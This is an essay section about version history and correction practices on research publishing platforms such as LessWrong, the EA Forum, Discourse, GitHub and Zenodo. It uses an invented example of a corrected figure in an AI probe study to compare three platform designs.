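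The size of the community could matter too. Many alignment researchers know each other, and an author can often name the people who used a result. RetractoBot's emails came from strangers and were about someone else's retraction. A personal message from the author, admitting the mistake and giving the right figure, might work much better, especially if the recipient can edit a blog post in five minutes instead of asking a journal for a correction. But people in a small field may learn a result in conversation and repeat it without opening the post, so no link or citation shows who needs the correction.

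Neither email trial tested any of this, and the citation studies did not include forum posts. A forum could run a trial with little effort. Whenever an author corrects a factual claim, the forum could decide at random whether to notify people whose posts link to it, and then count how many of the linking posts in each group have a correction three months later.

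## Building version history into a publishing platform

A platform can do part of the work of recording changes, so that less depends on how careful each author is. Its designers have to decide which edits create a new version, who can see old versions, whether authors must give a reason for a change, who is notified of it, which version a link opens, and what happens to comments on deleted text. LessWrong once planned answers to most of these questions.

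### LessWrong's three levels of revision

In late 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, released new editions of two books of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. The essays were originally blog posts, and LessWrong replaced the text of those posts with the text of the new editions. Many of the comments on the posts then stopped making sense, because they discussed mistakes or wording that the posts no longer contained.

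A LessWrong developer therefore built a system that kept the old versions of these posts and marked the comments written on those versions. On desktop computers only, an icon next to a post's date opened a list of every version since publication. The developer planned to offer the system to everyone soon, so that people could link to a particular version of a post, and hoped to notify a post's subscribers of new major versions.

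Replying to a reader's question, the developer explained that the system had three levels of change. They came from semantic versioning, a way of numbering software. A program numbered 2.4.1 becomes 3.0.0 after a change that breaks other programs relying on it, 2.5.0 after a new feature, and 2.4.2 after a bug fix. For posts, the levels worked as follows:

- **Major.** The change breaks the old discussion, so the site marks earlier comments as outdated.
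- **Minor.** The change adds something significant that people should hear about, but old comments and links still make sense. Readers get a notification.
- **Patch.** The author fixes a typo or something equally small. Nobody gets a notification, but a link to a specific version still opens the original text.

In the invented study of the lie-detecting probe, fixing a misspelt word would be a patch, and adding a second experiment would be a minor revision. Changing 94% to 71% should be a major revision, because people who discussed the 94% were responding to a claim that is no longer in the paper. But software developers use the patch number for bug fixes, and a researcher could easily think of a wrong figure as a bug and label the correction a patch.

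An edit appeared in the history only if the author ticked a box to mark it as significant. This kept the history short, but authors could leave the box unticked to hide a mistake, or forget to tick it when they were in a hurry.

The "outdated" mark is also rather crude, because it applies to every earlier comment, even those on sections that haven't changed. Suppose someone had warned in the first week that the probe might only be detecting long answers. Correcting the 94% figure would have marked that comment as outdated, although it later turned out to be the most important one on the page. A label such as "written on version 1" would be more accurate and let readers judge whether the comment still applies.

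### What LessWrong and the EA Forum show now

Outside the book posts, administrators can list major revisions, but the rest of the plan is harder to find. LessWrong's guide to its editor covers footnotes, co-authors and spoiler blocks but not version levels or notices to readers, though it is labelled out of date. LessWrong's 2026 guide for AI agents lists addresses where software can fetch posts and comments, but none for past versions. Programmers may still be able to get past versions through the site's older interface.

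LessWrong's database keeps old versions of text. *Forum Magnum*, a guide for developers of the site's software, explains that the code links long text fields to a table of revisions. The editor that LessWrong introduced in 2026 also saves versions periodically while people write. The stored revisions include drafts, so a public history would have to leave out anything from before publication, as the book feature did.

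The EA Forum ran on the same code until recently, so it probably stored revisions the same way. Its users had no easy way to know this, and the author who argued for improving posts in place thought the forum didn't archive earlier versions.

*EA Forum Update* (Etherington, 2026) announced on 29 June that the EA Forum was moving to a completely new codebase, separate from LessWrong's, starting with the home page and the page that displays posts. The rest will take another 12 to 18 months, and the forum has less than one full-time engineer. Etherington describes a new font and a new layout for the top of each post but doesn't mention a revision history. If LessWrong now built a revision history for its readers, the EA Forum would have to build its own.

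### Which edits create a version

Wikipedia stores every saved edit. Discourse, a popular program for running forums, does nearly the same. According to *How long are user edits visible to the public?*, a thread on its support forum, it doesn't record changes that an author makes within five minutes of posting. This keeps the history from filling up with typo corrections.

A large enough change creates a version even within those five minutes, as an administrator explains in *Is original version of post edited during moderation stored anywhere?* The administrator still thought the gap in the history too risky and set the period to zero. Correcting 94% to 71% within the five minutes would probably be too small a change to leave a record. If the forum had already emailed the post to subscribers, they would have a figure missing from the post's history.

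Codidact, a network of question-and-answer sites, hosted a discussion of a similar grace period, *Grace period for immediately noticed small errors*. One reply suggested merging an early edit into the original only if nobody had voted on or otherwise interacted with the post, and always letting moderators see the true history. Its writer wasn't sure this was worth it, since users would wonder why the site had recorded one edit separately and not another.

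A simpler idea in the same reply was to record every edit but not show "edited 4 min ago" on the page for very early ones. This seems the best choice for research posts, because readers don't see a notice for every corrected typo and anyone who needs the full record can open it.

Some publishers let a person decide what counts as a version. *Versioning History* lists the changes to an open textbook from CAUL, a council of university librarians in Australasia. A minor change raises the version number by 0.1, and a substantial one raises it to the next whole number. Corrections to spelling, grammar and broken links don't get an entry. New sections don't get one either, because the book is coming out in parts. A citation to version 1.2 therefore doesn't establish which sections existed when the citation was written.

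A list like this is far easier to read than a Wikipedia history, but it includes only what the editors chose to record. A platform can offer both by storing every edit automatically and asking authors to label the important ones. Readers would normally look at the labelled changes, but could check the others if they were suspicious.

### Who can open the old versions

Discourse shows old versions of posts to everyone unless an administrator turns this off, after which only staff can see them. Other readers still see a pencil icon on an edited post, but clicking it doesn't show them what changed, as a user noted in *Edited posts show for not registered users*. XenForo, another forum program, shows its history button only to people with permission, according to a reply to djbaxter (2019) in *History button below posts*.

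The forum of Privacy Guides, a nonprofit that gives advice on online privacy, runs on Discourse with edit history turned off. In *Why isn't post edit history visible on this forum?*, a user described an argument in which one person edited a message, making the other "look like a maniac" for replying to it. The second person posted links to copies on Archive.today to prove what the message had said.

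The accused author then explained that a moderator had removed the disputed passage. Because the version history was hidden, nobody could see the moderator's edit, and the author was blamed for it. Copies on an archive settled the matter, but Wikipedia's editors learned a few months later that the archive's operator had altered some of its pages. A public history would have shown the old text and who had changed it.

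On the forum for the Python programming language, which also runs on Discourse, users can click the pencil icon to see every change to a post and who made it, according to the guidelines quoted in *Community Guidelines on editing posts*. The guidelines also discourage substantial edits more than 15 minutes after posting.

GitHub is a site where programmers share and discuss code. Anyone who can read a comment there can also open its earlier versions with the changes marked, according to GitHub's *Comment edit history* (2018).

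A forum's operators can also change whether edits are visible, deliberately or by accident. Users of the Boing Boing forum found that their edit histories had become public after someone changed a batch of settings (*Edit history now public?*). At least one of them remembered having had a personal choice about this. In July 2026 a user of a chip maker's support forum complained that its new software no longer marked edited posts, as the old forum had, so that one of the user's own replies no longer made sense (TDK (2026), in *No way to see that a post was edited*).

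Anyone who cites a forum post relies on the forum to keep its history open for years. arXiv commits to this in its rules, but on most forums it depends on a setting. Letting each author choose whether to show the history, as Boing Boing apparently once did, would be worse for research, because authors with something to hide are the most likely to opt out.

### Reasons and notifications

A log of edits is of limited use without the earlier text. The WordPress support forums used to show a log but not the old versions. SergeyBiryukov, in *Forums*, asked for moderators to be able to see the old versions, partly because people generally didn't give a reason for an edit. Wikipedia editors can also leave the edit summary field empty.

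Requiring a reason for each edit doesn't ensure that readers get a useful one. The Privacy Guides forum has this requirement, but a user pointed out that it accepts any text and no longer shows the reason to the public. Another replied that they just hit random keys.

People may write better reasons for their edits if they can see where those reasons will appear. In *Edit notes, history, and edit history bugs*, James_B describes exploring the edit history on an MIT forum, liking how prominent the notes were, and planning to use them more. One user's plan is weak evidence, but prominent notes would be easy to try. A platform could require a reason when the author changes a number or labels the edit a correction, and leave the field optional otherwise.

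Readers who have already seen a post may not come back to it, so they can miss later edits. On the Python forum, people who follow discussions by email receive only the first version of each post. The 15-minute rule doesn't help them, because even an edit made after one minute doesn't appear in the email. According to the guidelines, email users should accept this.

A user in the same thread described a workaround for correcting comments on GitHub. The user posts the correction as a new reply, which emails everyone, then copies it into the original comment and deletes the reply. A forum could send such emails automatically, but only for corrections, because people would soon stop reading them if every edit sent one.

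*Alive publication*, an essay in favour of articles that their authors keep improving, describes a more ambitious proposal in which a specially coded reference would track the passage it cites. If the passage changed, the citing author would receive a notice, and the reference would be marked as possibly out of date until the author had looked at it. This works only if the citing text can also change, which is true of blog and forum posts but not of most journal articles.

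The trial of emails about retracted papers found no effect on later citations, so a notice alone may have little effect. The mark beside the reference is the more promising part of the proposal because readers can see it even if the citing author ignores the email.

### Which version a link opens

A stored version is hard to cite if it has no URL. In *Link directly to "Post History" (edit history)?*, a Discourse administrator asked for a link to a post's history to show users what a particular edit had changed, and learned that this wasn't possible at the time. The history was public, but someone citing an old version would have had to tell readers where to click.

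Owners of personal sites can give each version its own address by hand. The essay *Versioning prose*, for example, has a 2016 copy at an address that includes its date. The essay has since moved to a different part of the author's site, and such addresses last only if the owner keeps the old ones working.

Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, gives each version of a document its own DOI, plus a DOI that always leads to the newest version. People can cite a version's own DOI when quoting a specific number and the DOI for the newest version when recommending the work in general. The main drawback is that citations to one work are spread over several DOIs. Alignment researchers can already use Zenodo for a forum post by depositing a copy there.

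*Alive publication* argues that links should normally open the latest version, because older versions interest only historians and lawyers handling disputes over who was first. It favors the practice of the mathematics journal *Sigma*, which refers readers to the newest text and keeps earlier versions at the same address with a number added.

A link with no version number should open the newest text. But readers checking a quotation need old versions, so a link to a specific version should open that version, with a prominent notice that a newer one exists.

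### Marks on the text itself

Since 2012 Crossref has offered Crossmark, a "Check for updates" button that publishers place on their articles. Readers can click it to see whether an article has a newer version or has been retracted. Publishers also put the button in PDFs, so it still works in a copy saved years ago. Newsletters and forums could easily put a similar link in their emails.

The button shows a change only if the publisher reports it to Crossref, so it misses silent revisions, and readers have to click it to see the change. F1000Research, which publishes articles before peer review and then posts revised versions, instead shows a message over the page when someone opens an old version, with a link to the new one. *Alive publication* considers this more practical and expects the vast majority of readers to follow the link. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about the design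 rather than a measurement of what readers did.

The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American standards body, published recommendations in 2024 on how to mark retractions, removals and expressions of concern. NISO asks publishers to put the word "retracted" in the article's title, mark the text, publish a separate notice that links to the article, and send the information to indexes in a form that software can read. bioRxiv's "Withdrawn:" labels work in much the same way. NISO wrote its recommendations for these serious cases, so they are of little help with a single corrected number.

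It isn't clear how much any of these marks changes what people read or cite. Citations fall after a retraction, but a retraction comes with a notice, a label, index entries and sometimes news coverage, and citation studies can't separate the effect of each.

The arguments about forum histories rest on even less evidence, mostly single incidents that users remember. A platform could use its own logs to count how many readers of a corrected post open the history, and how many readers who arrive at an old version go on to the new one. If hardly anyone did either, the designers would know to put the correction in the text instead.

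### Articles in a public repository

*Distill*, an online machine learning journal that paused publication in 2021, kept its articles in public GitHub repositories. Each article ended with a section that invited readers to report mistakes and linked to a list of all changes since publication, so readers could find revisions without suspecting them or knowing where to look.

Git, the program behind these repositories, records who changed which line and when, together with a short message from the author. *Versioning prose* observes that tracking changes to prose this way feels rather like tracking changes to software, because the tools are the same. But Git marks a whole line as changed when one word in it changes, and a paragraph of prose may be a single line. Git also lists layout changes alongside changes to the argument, and many readers have never used GitHub.

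The owner of a Git repository can also rewrite its history and publish the result, and only people who had copied the repository beforehand could prove it. An author can't do this on arXiv, because the server controls the old versions. A repository is a good choice for an organisation that wants to be open about its revisions, but it protects readers less than arXiv does if the organisation wants to hide them.

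### The case against a public history

The strongest objection to public version history is privacy. Someone who accidentally pastes a password or home address into a post will edit it out at once, but the edit achieves little if old versions are public. A commenter in *We can no longer see post edits?*, a thread on a Minecraft software project's forum, pointed out that the author would then have to wait for a moderator to remove the post. On a popular forum this could take hours, and in the meantime curious and malicious users could use the history to go straight to the secret.

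The commenter also thought that casual readers didn't need old versions, since people edit posts for a reason. But they made an exception for posts about plugins, whose descriptions change often, so the history also serves as a record of releases. Research posts are much more like plugin posts than like ordinary conversation.

GitHub deals with the delay by letting authors, and anyone else with permission to change the project's files, remove the text of an old version themselves. Codidact has a similar feature for passwords and personal information, but the user who asked about typos thought that using it to remove typos would be an abuse.

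A tool that lets authors remove a leaked password from the version history could also be used to remove an embarrassing error. To limit this, a research platform could let authors hide an old version immediately but leave a visible entry with the date and a reason, such as "personal information". A moderator would check the hidden text within a few days and could restore it if it contained only a wrong number. Authors could then hide a leaked password within seconds, but could not hide a mistake for more than a few days.

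Another objection is that people will write less freely if all their mistakes stay visible. In *Is it possible for us ordinary users to see earlier versions*, a member of the Straight Dope message board remembers correcting a post during a brief period when old versions were public. Someone mocked the original mistake anyway. Ginsparg thinks a permanent record makes arXiv authors more careful, which is mostly good for papers. On a forum where people are supposed to share half-formed ideas, a permanent record could also keep nervous newcomers from posting, though no one knows how many.

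Some users would rather freeze posts than record every change. A commenter in *Reactivating expired edits*, on the Boing Boing forum, strongly opposed a public record of edits but had no objection to locking posts after a set time, with moderators making exceptions. The commenter doubted that anyone would change the tone of a discussion months later. Apple's developer forums limit how long people can edit their posts. In a reply to *Allow editing posts for longer on the Developer Forums*, a staff member called unlimited editing without a history "worrisome".

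Locking works well for conversation, but in research it would prevent the probe study's author from correcting her post, leaving the wrong figure at the top of the page and the right one in a comment. For authors to fix their mistakes, a platform has to allow late edits, and it then needs a version history.

### One correction under three designs

Suppose a commenter writes on Tuesday, the day before the other team cites the probe post, that 94% looks suspiciously high and asks whether the training and test data overlap. On Friday the researcher finds that they do and corrects the figure to 71%. A new reader first reads the post in April.

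The first design keeps old versions but shows them only to staff. The second lets anyone open a history of every edit, but old versions have no web addresses and authors rarely give reasons. The third also stores every edit, gives each version a web address and labels each comment with the version it was written on. The researcher marks her edit as a correction, and the platform asks her for a reason.

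| Person | Staff-only history | Public history of every edit | Labelled versions with addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early commenter | Finds 71% on returning, and seems to have misquoted the post | Can prove that the post gave 94%, but hears nothing unless they return | Gets a notification with the reason, and the comment has the label "written on version 1" |
| Citing author | Has a link that now opens a text with a different figure | Can direct doubtful readers to the history | Has a link that still opens the 94%, with a notice that a correction exists |
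| New reader | Sees 71% and a puzzling comment about 94% | Can find the change by searching through the edits, usually without a reason | Sees 71%, the old figure and the reason for the change |

Even with the third design, the citing team won't learn about the correction unless one of them follows the post or opens the link again. The platform could have notified them if they had cited the post in another post on the same forum, but it can't detect a citation in a paper published elsewhere.

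The third design also depends on the researcher labeling her edit honestly. If she called it a typo, the commenter would get no notification and the new reader would see no note. The link to version 1 would still open the text with 94%, but this protects the citing team only if they used that link, and most people copy the address at the top of the browser. A "cite this post" button that copies the current version's own link would make the safer link easier to use.
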